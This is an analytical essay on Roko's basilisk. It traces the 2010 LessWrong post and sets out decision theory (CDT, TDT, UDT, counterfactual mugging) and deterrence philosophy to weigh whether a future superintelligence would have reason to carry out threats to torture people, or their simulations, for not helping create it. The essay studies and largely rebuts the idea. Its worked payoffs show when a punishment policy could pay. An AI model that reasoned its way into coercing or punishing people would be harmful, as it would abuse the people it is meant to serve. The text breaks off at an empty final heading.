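# The objection that Roko's basilisk would have no reason to carry out its threat

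## Roko's 2010 argument and the decision theory behind it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human, that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did too little to bring it about. A user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 to LessWrong, a community blog that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had started the year before. It is named after the legendary creature that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument was supposedly dangerous. Roko thought the AI would single out people who had considered it. Most commenters rejected the idea, objecting that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone for the past. Whether that objection works depends on what gives an agent a reason to act, which is a question for decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose. Roko's argument relies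 on an unorthodox decision theory and makes little sense without it.

### What Roko posted

The post was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The day before, in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* (2010), Roko had complained that people who give generously to the most effective charities suffer for it, because their gifts do a little good to each of billions of strangers, who don't notice, and leave less for friends, partners and children, who do notice and retaliate. Roko was thinking above all of people who gave money or time to reducing existential risks, dangers that could destroy humanity or its future. In the second post, Roko looked for ways to lighten the burden on these people and brought up the threat from the AI along the way.

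The AI in Roko's argument was benevolent. Roko was an intern at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), the organisation behind LessWrong, which wanted a "friendly" superintelligence that would preserve what human beings value. In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed a goal for such a machine called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which the AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky has described that proposal as obsolete as of 2004, but according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the sceptics' site RationalWiki, people were still discussing it as a current plan in 2010.

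Roko reasoned roughly that a benevolent superintelligence could save many of the more than 150,000 people who die every day, so each day of delay before it exists is a loss by its own standards. More money for the cause would shorten the delay, and people who foresaw punishment for giving too little would give more. The AI therefore "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than their whole disposable income. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act one may later not want to perform. If some of the donors were dead by then, the AI could build simulations of them and punish those.

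The threat did not apply to indifferent people. Someone who had never thought about existential risk could not have foreseen the punishment, so it could not have motivated them. Roko imagined a future of "fun and plenty" for such people and "a living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help. Anyone who had followed the argument this far was in an even worse position, because they were better able to simulate the AI's reasoning. Roko granted that this would be unjust, and called it the "oh-so-very utilitarian" kind of injustice.

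Roko's post offered donors an escape. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of reality, so a donor who firmly resolved to give away any winnings would, in some branch, have paid what the AI demanded. In the comments, Roko drew a larger conclusion, that the institute should replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). LessWrong's wiki page treats this as the point of the post: if an AI built to serve human values would torture the people who worked to create it, nobody should build an AI on that plan. Roko was closer to arguing against Yudkowsky's programme than to promoting it, as RationalWiki's editors at first thought. Their article still compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager, as though its purpose were to frighten people into donating.

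Yudkowsky replied angrily to the post, deleted it and its comments within four hours, and banned the subject from LessWrong until October 2015. For most of that time, outsiders relied on RationalWiki to learn about the argument. Even an academic study, Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), cites RationalWiki's copy of the post.

### The prisoner's dilemma, against a stranger and against a copy

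Roko's argument set one of Yudkowsky's ideas against another. CEV supplied the AI's goal. Yudkowsky's decision theory supplied the means by which an AI might influence people who lived before it. The usual way into that theory is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players must either cooperate or defect without knowing the other's move. LessWrong's wiki uses these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
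|---|---|---|
| **The first player cooperates** | $10 each | nothing for the first, $15 for the other |
| **The first player defects** | $15 for the first, nothing for the other | $1 each |

Suppose the other player is a stranger. If the stranger cooperates, defecting pays $15 and cooperating pays $10. If the stranger defects, defecting pays $1 and cooperating pays nothing. If the stranger cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating pays 10*p* dollars on average and defecting pays 15*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 4*p* dollars more. Defecting is therefore better however likely the stranger is to cooperate. The stranger can make the same calculation, so both players defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

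That calculation applies causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent should judge each act only by what it can cause and choose the best. CDT is the most popular theory among professional decision theorists. One player's move has no effect on the other's, so a CDT agent treats *p* as the same whichever move it makes, even if it doesn't know the value.

If the stranger is replaced with an exact copy of the first player in the same situation, the two will make the same move, and both know it. Only two of the four cells in the table are still possible, so they get $10 each if they cooperate and $1 each if they defect. Cooperating is better, but a CDT agent still defects. Its move does not cause the copy's move, so it still treats *p* as fixed, and for any fixed *p* defecting comes out ahead by the same 1 + 4*p*. The copy reasons the same way, and they get $1 each.

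Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's attempt to repair this. He sketched it on LessWrong in August 2009, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and set it out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). A TDT agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs that procedure or accurately predicts it. Two calculators of the same model, given the same sum, show the same answer, though no signal passes between them. Anyone who imagines the first showing a different answer should imagine the second doing so too. The TDT agent regards itself and its copy in the same way. If its procedure outputs "cooperate", *p* is 1 and it gets $10. If the output is "defect", *p* is 0 and it gets $1, so it cooperates. Yudkowsky (2010) argues that the CDT agent's mistake is to consider a contradictory world, in which a single computation gives different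 answers in different places.

A TDT agent still defects, like anyone else, against a stranger whose thinking has no connection with its own. The wiki's condition for cooperation is that both players run TDT and have common knowledge of this, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. But the connection need not be perfect. If the shared reasoning makes the two moves match with probability *q*, whichever move the agent picks, then cooperating has an expected value of 10*q* and defecting 15 − 14*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 62.5 per cent.

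Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gave the theory's core procedure but put off the full formal algorithm. Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) presents a compact account of TDT alongside its rivals. Yudkowsky also developed a successor with Nate Soares, which they describe in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers argue about the same question through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to them in 1969. A being with a flawless record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first is transparent and holds $1,000. The second is opaque, and the being has put $1 million in it if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the chooser would take both. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and both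 boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. It nearly always leaves with $1,000. A TDT agent treats the being's prediction as another instance of its own decision procedure, takes only the opaque box, and leaves with $1 million. Defenders of CDT reply that the difference in wealth doesn't make taking one box rational, because the being has simply decided to reward irrationality.

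The two camps agree that a CDT agent should bind itself to take only the opaque box if it can do so before the being makes its prediction, because the commitment will then cause the being to put the money in. Yudkowsky observes that the same agent, once the boxes were in front of it, would wish it were free to take both. So a CDT agent can have good reason to precommit to something it will later regret, if it can do so early enough.

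### From acts to policies

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and LessWrong contributor, grew tired of waiting for Yudkowsky to publish and proposed an alternative, now known as updateless decision theory (UDT). *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes the agent as a program that chooses what its source code should return for a given input, considering everything that would follow wherever that code runs or another program predicts its output. An ordinary reasoner discards the possibilities that new information rules out and then picks the best act for the world it finds itself in, but a UDT agent keeps those possibilities in its calculation.

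In Dai's first example, an agent has $100. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent to hand over the $100. If the coin lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. The coin lands heads, so paying now would lose $100 and gain nothing. Before the toss, however, an agent disposed to pay could expect to end up with $5,050 on average (nothing on heads, $10,100 on tails), compared with $100 for an agent disposed to refuse. A UDT agent pays, while a CDT agent refuses, though it would have committed itself to paying if asked early enough.

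Dai's first version still chose its output for each input separately, which caused a problem that LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates with another coin. The agent sees how the coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. Someone simulates what it would have asked for had the coin landed the other way, and it gets nothing unless the two answers match. An agent that chooses each answer separately may ask for $10 if it expects its counterpart to do the same. The revised theory fixes this by having the agent choose both answers together. The agent picks the best policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet, judged by the beliefs it held before making any observations, and follows it. Such an agent always asks for $20. It behaves as though it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, without having to think of them all beforehand. UDT is also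 incomplete, because there is no settled account of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that the agent has not yet worked out, including facts about its own future choices.

### Alice and Bob

Agents that cooperate because each understands how the other reasons do not have to be in the same place or alive at the same time. In March 2010, a few months before Roko's post, another LessWrong contributor, Stuart Armstrong, pointed out that if such agents can strike bargains without communicating, perhaps they can also make threats. This is called acausal blackmail. The threat works only because the victim predicts the threatener's behavior, with no message or other causal contact between them.

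LessWrong's wiki reconstructs Roko's version with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob does not exist yet, but Alice is certain that he will, and she knows his source code exactly. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice can therefore work out what Bob will do if she refuses, and she seems to have to pay, although he has never asked her for anything. In Roko's scenario, Alice is a donor in 2010, Bob is the AI built on CEV, and the sum is everything she can spare.

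Even a CDT agent in Alice's place would pay if it believed what it read in Bob's code, because the payment comes first and causes Bob to treat the payer better. The argument depends mainly on Bob, and on whether an agent that chooses its acts by their merits would ever have code like that. Suppose Alice has refused. Punishing her would use up resources, and if Bob is a CDT agent, he considers only what the punishment can cause. It cannot cause Alice to pay, because she has already decided, so he does not punish her. (He would not have rewarded her for paying, either.) Alice foresees this by reading his code and keeps her money. A CDT agent can avoid this kind of difficulty in Newcomb's problem by binding itself early, but Bob cannot, because he does not exist until after Alice has chosen.

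A TDT or UDT agent in Bob's place can reason differently. Because Alice has modelled him accurately, she in effect has a copy of his source code in her head, and their decisions are connected much as the two copies' moves are in the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever his decision procedure returns for the case in which she refuses is also what she foresaw when deciding whether to pay. She therefore had a reason to pay if it returns "punish", but not if it returns "let it go".

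## The case that the threat is empty

According to the usual objection, by the time the AI exists, the person it threatened has already refused, and punishing them can no longer secure their help. Carrying out the threat would use resources and gain the AI nothing, so it will not do so, and anyone who foresees this can safely refuse.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gains 100 if a person helps to create it and loses 1 by punishing someone. The person loses 10 by helping and 1,000 if the AI punishes them.

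| What happens | Result for the person | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person helps | −10 | 100 |
| The person refuses and the AI punishes them | −1,000 | −1 |
| The person refuses and the AI lets it go | 0 | 0 |

Someone who was sure that the AI would carry out its threat would help, because −10 is better than −1,000. The AI would then collect its 100 without having to punish anybody, which is why the scheme would appeal to it.

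Reasoning backwards from the last decision shows that the threat fails. Once the person has refused, the AI gets −1 by punishing them and 0 by not punishing them, so it doesn't punish them. The person can work this out in advance, so they are choosing between −10 for helping and 0 for refusing, and they refuse.

A harsher punishment would not give the AI a reason to carry it out. If the person's loss rose from 1,000 to a million, the AI would still get −1 from punishing and 0 from not punishing. Making the punishment easier to carry out would not change this either, as long as the AI still lost something by punishing. If it lost nothing, it would have no reason to prefer either course, and the argument could not settle what it would do. The argument also fails if the AI likes punishing people or thinks that those who refused deserve to suffer, because it then values punishing them for its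 own sake. But Roko's AI was benevolent, so the person's suffering should count as a loss for the AI too. If it gave that suffering the same weight as its own losses, punishing would leave it worse off by 1,001.

The person does need to be very confident that the threat is empty, though. If they think the AI will follow through with probability *r*, they expect to lose 1,000*r* by refusing, which is more than the 10 they would lose by helping once *r* is above 1 per cent. With a punishment of a million, the threshold falls to 0.001 per cent. The objection therefore has to establish that the AI would have no reason to punish at all, not just that a superintelligence would probably have better things to do.

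### Credible threats and reputation

Game theorists call a threat credible if it would still be worth carrying out when the time came. Suppose a shop warns a potential competitor that it will sell at a loss if the competitor opens across the street. Once the competitor has opened, a price war would hurt them both, so the shop would do better to share the customers. A competitor who understands this will ignore the warning.

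The economist Reinhard Selten turned this test into a formal requirement, now called subgame perfection, in 1965. A player's plan must be the best available at every point the game could reach, including points it will never reach if everyone keeps to their plans. The worked example has two Nash equilibria, pairs of plans in which neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone. In one, the person refuses and the AI plans to let refusals go. In the other, the person helps and the AI plans to punish refusals. The plan to punish doesn't leave the AI worse off as long as the person helps, because the AI never has to carry it out. Selten's requirement rules out that plan because an AI that did meet a refusal would do better not to punish it.

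People do carry out threats that harm themselves, usually to protect their reputation. Selten's later example was a chain store with branches in twenty towns and a possible competitor in each. If the store fights the first competitor at a loss, it may scare off the other nineteen. But reasoning backward from the last town implies that even this would not work. The store has no reason to fight in the last town, so fighting in the second-to-last would deter nobody, and so on back to the first. Selten called this a paradox because he found the reasoning valid but still thought a sensible manager would fight.

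The AI could not benefit from this effect, because it would be punishing people for failing to help bring it into existence, and nobody can face that choice once it exists. It is in the position of the chain store in the twentieth town, where even Selten's sensible manager has no later competitors to deter. If there were later people to influence, a small effect would be enough. In the worked example, if punishing one person made a later person even 2 percentage points more likely to help, the AI would gain 2 on average and lose 1.

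The AI might still want to frighten people into something else, such as obeying it in the future, but it could do that more directly by punishing disobedience when it happened. Roko also described the AI as a "singleton", which usually means a single agent with no rivals, and such an agent would hardly need a fearsome reputation. An AI with competitors might have more use for one, so the objection is somewhat weaker in that case.

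Another standard way to make a threat credible is to commit to it irrevocably before the other side decides. Roko suggested that the AI might have precommitted in this way, but an agent that considers only what it can cause would, like Bob, come into existence too late to do so.

### Other rebuttals

Several other rebuttals also end with the advice to ignore the basilisk, but they have different weaknesses, and it helps to keep them apart.

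One argument is that a friendly AI would not torture anybody. RationalWiki's article quotes Yudkowsky as putting the probability of a friendly AI torturing people who didn't help it exist at "~0", and adding that if he had expected this of some design, he would have built a different AI. Others soon cited the figure as reassurance. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong discussion from November 2014, just after the webcomic xkcd alluded to the basilisk, one user asked whether refusing, on Yudkowsky's authority, to give in would offer any protection. TobyBartels replied that there was nothing to be protected from, because the probability was about zero.

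This argument depends on the AI's values and the care of its builders, so it doesn't apply to an AI built by somebody less careful. Yudkowsky later explained that it had been obvious to him in 2010 that no AI built on CEV would behave as Roko feared. He was worried about the whole class of similar scenarios. Friendliness alone doesn't settle the matter either. Roko's AI was supposed to punish people *because* it was benevolent, since an earlier start would save a great many lives. One answer, which LessWrong's wiki attributes to Yudkowsky, is that torture and blackmail are contrary to human values whatever they achieve. The other answer returns to the objection that the AI has no motive, since the torture would save nobody when the AI has already started as early as it ever will.

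Another rebuttal is that Roko picked one imaginary AI out of countless others. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky made this point in the original discussion, saying that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI. A commenter in *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), a thread on the community site MetaFilter, suggested that an AI that did not want to exist might punish the people who *had* helped. Suppose the person in the worked example gives probability *a* to an AI that punishes refusers and *b* to one that punishes helpers. Refusing then has an expected loss of 1,000*a* and helping one of 10 + 1,000*b*, so helping is better only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1 percentage point.

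Philosophers call this the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager, and according to RationalWiki, Roko accepted in 2020 that it applies to the basilisk. It works even if every one of these AIs would carry out its threat, so it doesn't depend on their motives. But the probabilities have to be close, so it wouldn't work for someone who thought AIs glad to exist were much more likely than AIs that resented existing.

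Another rebuttal is that a copy is not the person. If the AI can only punish a simulation, and people don't regard a simulation's pain as their own, the 1,000 in the worked example becomes zero and they will refuse even if punishment is certain. The AI would then have no reason to threaten them. Several MetaFilter users took this view, and another user replied that people cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. A simpler objection to the rebuttal is that some donors might live to see the AI, which could then punish them in person.

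The novelist Charles Stross argued that people alive today would be too remote from the AI's creation to blame if it grew out of a simple "seed" program that repeatedly improved itself. RationalWiki's editors quote him as comparing holding them responsible to "punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother". But Roko had already conceded that the punishment would be unjust. An unjust threat can still work, so Stross's objection doesn't settle what the AI would gain by following through.

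### Who made the objection, and when

According to LessWrong's wiki, commenters on Roko's post raised this objection immediately. The wiki page dates from October 2015, more than five years after Yudkowsky deleted the comments, and its opening summary doesn't name any of the commenters. RationalWiki's editors, who are generally hostile to LessWrong, agree that the deleted comments contained "extensive refutation" of Roko's ideas, but don't explain the refutations. They also describe frightened commenters who complained that merely reading the post had made their own punishment more likely. There is therefore good evidence that many readers rejected the argument in July 2010, but weaker evidence that this objection was their main reason.

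In his own reply that month, Yudkowsky instead told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because doing so was "the only possible thing" that could give them a motive to follow through. This assumes that they could have such a motive, and Yudkowsky did not argue that an AI which already exists has nothing to gain by following through. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and was not sure that he knew it himself.

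For the next four years, outsiders had little chance to learn what Yudkowsky thought was wrong with the argument. The MetaFilter thread opened on 15 June 2014 with a passage in RationalWiki's wording. According to that passage, Yudkowsky thought the basilisk would not work but would not explain why, because he did not consider it "provably safe" to discuss acausal trade with possible superintelligences, meaning bargains between agents that have no contact.

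Half an hour later, a commenter called Jonathan Livengood tried to break the argument into steps and got stuck on the idea that the AI might gain something by torturing people who were long dead. He knew that TDT was supposed to supply the missing motive. But TDT gives the same advice as CDT in most cases that don't resemble Newcomb's problem, and he could not see the resemblance. The story of Alice and Bob does resemble Newcomb's problem, because Alice predicts what Bob will do and acts on her prediction, as the being with the boxes does, and Bob is in the chooser's position.

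Yudkowsky explained himself in an August 2014 Reddit comment, which LessWrong's wiki reproduces. He called the AI's lack of any incentive to follow through the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk, since the AI would spend resources for no gain. He then restated this intuition in terms of causal decision theory (CDT). From the AI's point of view, carrying out the threat cannot physically cause a better past, because causes do not run backwards in time.

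Yudkowsky qualified this objection in his next paragraph. He wrote that CDT is not the only decision theory, and that the academic literature contains many challenges to the idea that rational agents must always defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. If blackmail is formalised in the same way, most of those challenges also count against the obvious objection to the basilisk. Both arguments depend on holding the other agent's move fixed and choosing the better reply. Anyone who rejects that step when two copies play each other needs a further reason to accept it in Bob's case. Yudkowsky still thought the basilisk failed, and went on to other obstacles that do not depend on CDT.

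RationalWiki's later text is less consistent. In a version from March 2021, the editors write that the AI's motives do not look rational "at first glance" to readers new to LessWrong's ideas. The usual purposes of punishment, such as deterrence, rehabilitation and enforcing cooperation, seem not to apply, which leaves only revenge. The editors then explain that TDT and acausal trade are supposed to supply the motive, as though the objection were a beginner's misunderstanding. Further down, they use the same objection to reassure readers who are worried about the basilisk. They write that the AI would have to think it worth punishing a simulation even though the AI already exists and the punishment "would not affect you". That phrase conflates the point that punishment comes too late to change anyone's decision with the separate point that a simulation is somebody else.

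LessWrong's wiki now states the objection more carefully than it once did. An earlier version, preserved in the page's revision history, said that once the AI exists "it can't affect the probability of its existence", so torturing people for their past decisions would waste resources. A defender of TDT would dispute the assumption that an AI's choice has no bearing on what people did before it existed. An editor, probably Rob Bensinger in August 2022, changed the wording. The page now says that the AI will "by default" regard such torture as a waste because it "doesn't causally further its plans", which limits the claim to what the AI can cause.

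## The case that the AI could have a reason to punish anyway

The objection concerns a single act of punishment, carried out after the person has already refused to help. A defender of the basilisk can reply that the relevant choice is the AI's policy, because people decide whether to help by working out how the AI treats refusers. A policy of punishing them can benefit the AI overall, even if it sometimes requires a punishment that is not worth carrying out on its own.

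### What the policy is worth

In the worked example, the AI gains 100 when a person helps and loses 1 when it punishes someone. Suppose that nobody would help an AI that let refusals go, but that a share *p* of people would help if they correctly foresaw punishment. For each person who faces the choice, a policy of punishing refusers is worth, on average,

100*p* − (1 − *p*) = 101*p* − 1.

A policy of never punishing refusals is worth 0, so punishing is the better policy once *p*, the share of people who give in, is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If one person in ten gives in, the AI gains an average of 9.1 per person, even though it loses something each time it punishes someone.

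The calculation is less favourable for a benevolent AI. If it counts people's losses as its own, it gains 90 from each helper and loses 1,001 from each punishment, so *p* has to be above about 92 per cent. Threatening people with a loss of 20 would lower the threshold to about 19 per cent, and that loss would still be worse for them than the 10 they lose by helping. The threshold would also fall if each helper were worth far more than 100, as Roko might say of anyone who hastens the arrival of a machine that saves 150,000 lives a day. A benevolent AI could therefore have a reason to threaten people, but it would want the mildest threat that worked, which need not be "a living hell".

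### Nuclear deterrence

Philosophers had argued about the same conflict between act and policy during the Cold War. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a country that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because a bluff would probably be discovered. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

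Kavka argued that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on, because the intention itself may prevent an attack without harming anyone. But a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention, since it knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. Kavka concluded that it might be right for such an agent to corrupt itself by becoming someone who would retaliate. Strategists already knew that a defender could make a threat believable by handing control to a vengeful person or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka treated the defender's corrupted future self as another agent to which the defender could hand control.

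Kavka was writing about morality, while the question about the AI is whether punishing would serve its aims. David Gauthier took up the question of aims in 1984, arguing that the country would be rational to retaliate. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out the argument in steps. Forming the intention to retaliate is rational because it best serves the country's aims, and nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Retaliating must therefore be rational too, although it achieves nothing when the time comes. On this view, an act is rational if the intention or disposition behind it is rational. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, similarly held that someone who may legitimately make a threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out.

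Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agreed with most of Gauthier's paper but rejected that inference. Forming an intention to retaliate today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. Lewis saw nothing inconsistent in calling the first right and the second wrong, though he thought it sad that the first might cause the second.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) supports Lewis's side with a story about a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats no longer work. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational. If acts were rational because they came from useful dispositions, burning the manuscripts would be rational too, which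 Parfit finds hard to believe.

Mark Vorobej criticized Gauthier's argument in *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986). According to MacIntosh, Vorobej granted that agents should act on whichever disposition serves them best, but argued that this changes from a disposition to retaliate to a disposition not to once an attack has happened. An agent that followed Gauthier's advice would therefore drop the threat as soon as it failed to prevent an attack. MacIntosh agrees that Gauthier's argument doesn't work, but thinks the country should change what it wants. If it came to prefer retaliating, it could retaliate rationally in the ordinary sense.

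Gauthier later gave up part of his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. When one wants to stop contributing, the other threatens to let the lane go to ruin if he does. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves the second farmer worse off than if he had never made it, and Gauthier no longer thought the farmer would have a reason to do so. But he made an exception for general policies. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may have reason to do so even when retaliating hurts it, provided the whole policy has left the firm better off than having none.

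By this later standard, an AI that had won over one person in ten could have reason to punish the other nine, because it would still have gained overall. If everybody had refused, it would have no reason to punish anyone.

Someone deciding whether to help the AI needs to know whether it would punish them, not which of these philosophers is right about rationality. Kavka, Lewis and Parfit all allow that an agent can have good reason to become an agent that carries out pointless threats. A country can do this before its enemy decides whether to attack, but the AI does not exist until after people have decided whether to help.

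### Can the AI commit itself in time?

Several LessWrong users argued about this in November 2014, in the discussion under *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. One of them, Jiro, offered to "save the Basilisk" from the objection. Jiro argued that an AI committed to punishing refusers does slightly worse in the possible worlds where people refuse but gains in the worlds where they give in, so it does better on average.

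Another user, bogus, replied that precommitment is redundant between agents who deal with each other only through prediction, because each side's bargaining position "is whatever it is". Jiro answered that the AI can commit itself after people decide, as long as it does so before it learns what they decided. A third user, wedrifid, objected that nothing can precommit before it exists, however good it is at acausal reasoning.

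Jiro's condition would not be enough to motivate a CDT agent to punish. An agent that starts up without knowing who helped can still work out that punishing each refuser will leave it worse off by 1, and that nothing it does now will change how many refusers there are. Its ignorance gives it a reason to punish only if it also treats its choice as connected with people's earlier predictions of it. An AI that chooses its policy as though it had not yet learned anything does not need to decide before looking in the box, because looking would not change its choice. It does not need to precommit either, so wedrifid's point is not a problem for it.

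Jiro and bogus also disagreed about whether threats would be worthwhile. While bogus suggested that an AI that was sure to exist could offer rewards instead, and that people would rather deal with an AI that did, Jiro expected a mixture of the two. One advantage of threats is that the AI has to deliver a promised reward whenever the offer succeeds, but has to carry out a punishment only when the threat fails. When wedrifid argued that the AI would punish nobody if nobody helped to create it, Jiro pointed out that Roko's AI was trying to make people build it *sooner*, and that it could still arrive later without their help.

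### Paying after a lost coin toss

A UDT agent does not need to precommit. In the coin-toss example from Wei Dai's account of UDT, the agent hands over $100 after losing the toss because a predictor would have given it $10,000 if it had won, for being the sort of agent that pays when it loses. The puzzle is known as counterfactual mugging and comes from Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor.

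Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* rules out the usual reasons for paying. The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it could not commit to paying beforehand. It will never meet the predictor again, so it has no reputation to protect. The only remaining reason to pay is that paying was part of the best policy, judged from before the toss. The AI is in much the same position when it deals with someone who refused. It is too late to commit itself, it has no reputation to protect, and punishing brings a small, certain loss. Any gain from punishing comes from what other people did, or what this person might have done, because they foresaw the AI's policy.

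Like CDT, evidential decision theory advises against paying, according to *Counterfactual mugging*, an older page from LessWrong's wiki. Under this theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The page describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined. Roko's argument therefore has firmer support from UDT than from TDT, the theory commentators usually connect with it.

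A UDT AI would compare policies by the value each had before it learned who had helped. By that measure, "punish refusers" would be worth 101*p* − 1. If that was positive, the AI would punish a refuser even though it gained nothing further by doing so. It would treat the refusal like the lost toss, as an outcome that the policy had already allowed for.

The comparison has limits. A fair coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent's policy is, but *p* depends on how people choose to respond to threats. Nesov's predictor is also reliable by definition, while Roko's argument requires that ordinary people can foresee what a superintelligence will do. Whether the AI had a reason to punish would also depend heavily on its initial beliefs. If its builders made it certain from the start of exactly who had refused, it would never have held beliefs under which punishing those people looked worthwhile.

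### An AI that rewrites itself

An AI might start out with causal decision theory (CDT) and then change its own code. It would have good reason to, since a CDT agent loses money to predictors in cases where an agent using a different theory would not. But the change would not lead it to punish people for failing to help create it.

Suppose the AI rewrites itself on 1 January. People who study it after that date will be studying the new code, so the rewrite can cause them to expect punishment if they refuse. The AI therefore has reason to become an agent that really will punish those who refuse. But the rewrite can't affect a prediction that someone made in December. Punishing that person would still use resources and gain the AI nothing, so the AI would write an exception for them into its new code.

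In Newcomb's problem, likewise, the rewritten agent would take only the opaque box if the being examined the agent after 1 January and then made its prediction, but it would still take both boxes if the being had made its prediction in December.

A CDT agent that rewrites itself thus honours only bargains that begin after the rewrite. In Roko's story, people make their predictions before the AI exists, so it would have no reason to punish them however thoroughly it redesigned itself. For the threat to work in this way, the AI's builders would have to give it something like UDT at the start.

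### Thinking in "sufficient detail"

Even a UDT AI gains nothing from a policy of punishment unless people's choices depend on what it would really do. Suppose 30 per cent of people would help out of fear, whether or not the AI would actually punish anyone. It would get 30 per person if it spared the others and 29.3 if it punished them. The share *p* in the earlier calculation can therefore include only people who help because they accurately foresee the AI's policy and who would not have helped otherwise.

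An AI could have a reason to punish people who can predict its behavior accurately, which explains why Yudkowsky warned Roko in July 2010 not to think about blackmailers in "sufficient detail". Someone with only a vague idea of a vengeful AI would have the same idea whether or not the real AI was vengeful, so the AI could gain nothing by punishing them. But if they could follow the AI's reasoning accurately, their fear would depend on what it was going to do, and it would have something to gain by punishing.

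Yudkowsky gave this as a reason for banning the post, along with the nightmares it might cause. In the same comment, which LessWrong's wiki reproduces, he suggested that a friendly AI could cancel out whatever people did under real blackmail. In the worked example, that would reduce the blackmailer's 100 to zero, which would remove its motive.

Yudkowsky conceded in 2014 that most challenges to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also challenge the simple objection. Gauthier's later theory challenges only mutual defection. He thought that a farmer whose neighbour had helped with his harvest should help in return, even if he was about to sell up, move to Florida and never see the neighbour again. A CDT agent with the same selfish aims would leave without helping. Yet Gauthier rejected carrying out a single threat that had failed. The farmer who returns the help is still better off than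 if he had never promised it, whereas someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if they had never made it. A UDT agent would not make this distinction, because it judges the policy by all the ways things might have gone, including those in which the threat succeeded.

### Motives that need no special theory

An AI might also punish people because its builders designed it to. DanArmak raised this possibility in the 2014 LessWrong discussion, after wondering why anybody needed acausal trade to explain the basilisk. People might help build a punishing AI for fear that others would build it first and that it would then punish everyone who had not helped. The AI would punish them because it was built to, just as Kavka's automatic machine would retaliate.

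The builders' reasoning would be ordinary too. With the earlier payoffs, a person is better off joining if the chance that others will finish the machine is above 1 per cent. Someone who refuses alone is not protected, as wedrifid also pointed out, because other people can still give in. If everyone refused, nobody would build the AI and nobody would suffer. DanArmak saw no strong reason to think anyone was going to build it.

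The objection can still be raised against the builders. While they need recruits, it helps them to announce that the AI will punish anyone who stays out. Once the AI is ready, the threat can't bring them any more help, so they gain nothing by leaving the punishment in its design. But unlike the AI, they exist while other people are still deciding whether to help, so they could commit themselves to the punishment in time to influence those decisions. They might also be vindictive enough to leave it in anyway. Either way, the result would be very different from Roko's AI, whose builders wanted it to serve human values.

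Fear could also give an AI a motive. Suppose it suspects that it is living in a simulation run by a more powerful being, which will punish it unless it punishes the people who refused to help. Punishing them could then protect the AI from future harm, a benefit that even a CDT agent would count. If the being's punishment would be 1,000 times as bad for the AI as the effort of punishing people, that effort would be worthwhile as long as the chance that such a being existed was above 0.1 per cent. But the being might equally punish AIs for cruelty, so the AI would face the same "many gods" problem as a worried donor. The being would also need a motive of its own, since punishing the AI for sparing people would not change the AI's past decision.

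In a stranger version, the simulator is the person the AI is threatening. If that person could predict the AI only by running a complete copy of it, the AI could not tell whether it was the original or the copy. If it was the copy, deciding to punish would cause the person to help, which a CDT agent that cared about the original's success would count as a gain. If it thought both possibilities equally likely, deciding to punish would offer a 50% chance of gaining 100 and a 50% chance of losing 1, so it would decide to punish. However, this threat would work only on someone who could already run a superintelligence.

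## The case that the threat fails even against such an AI

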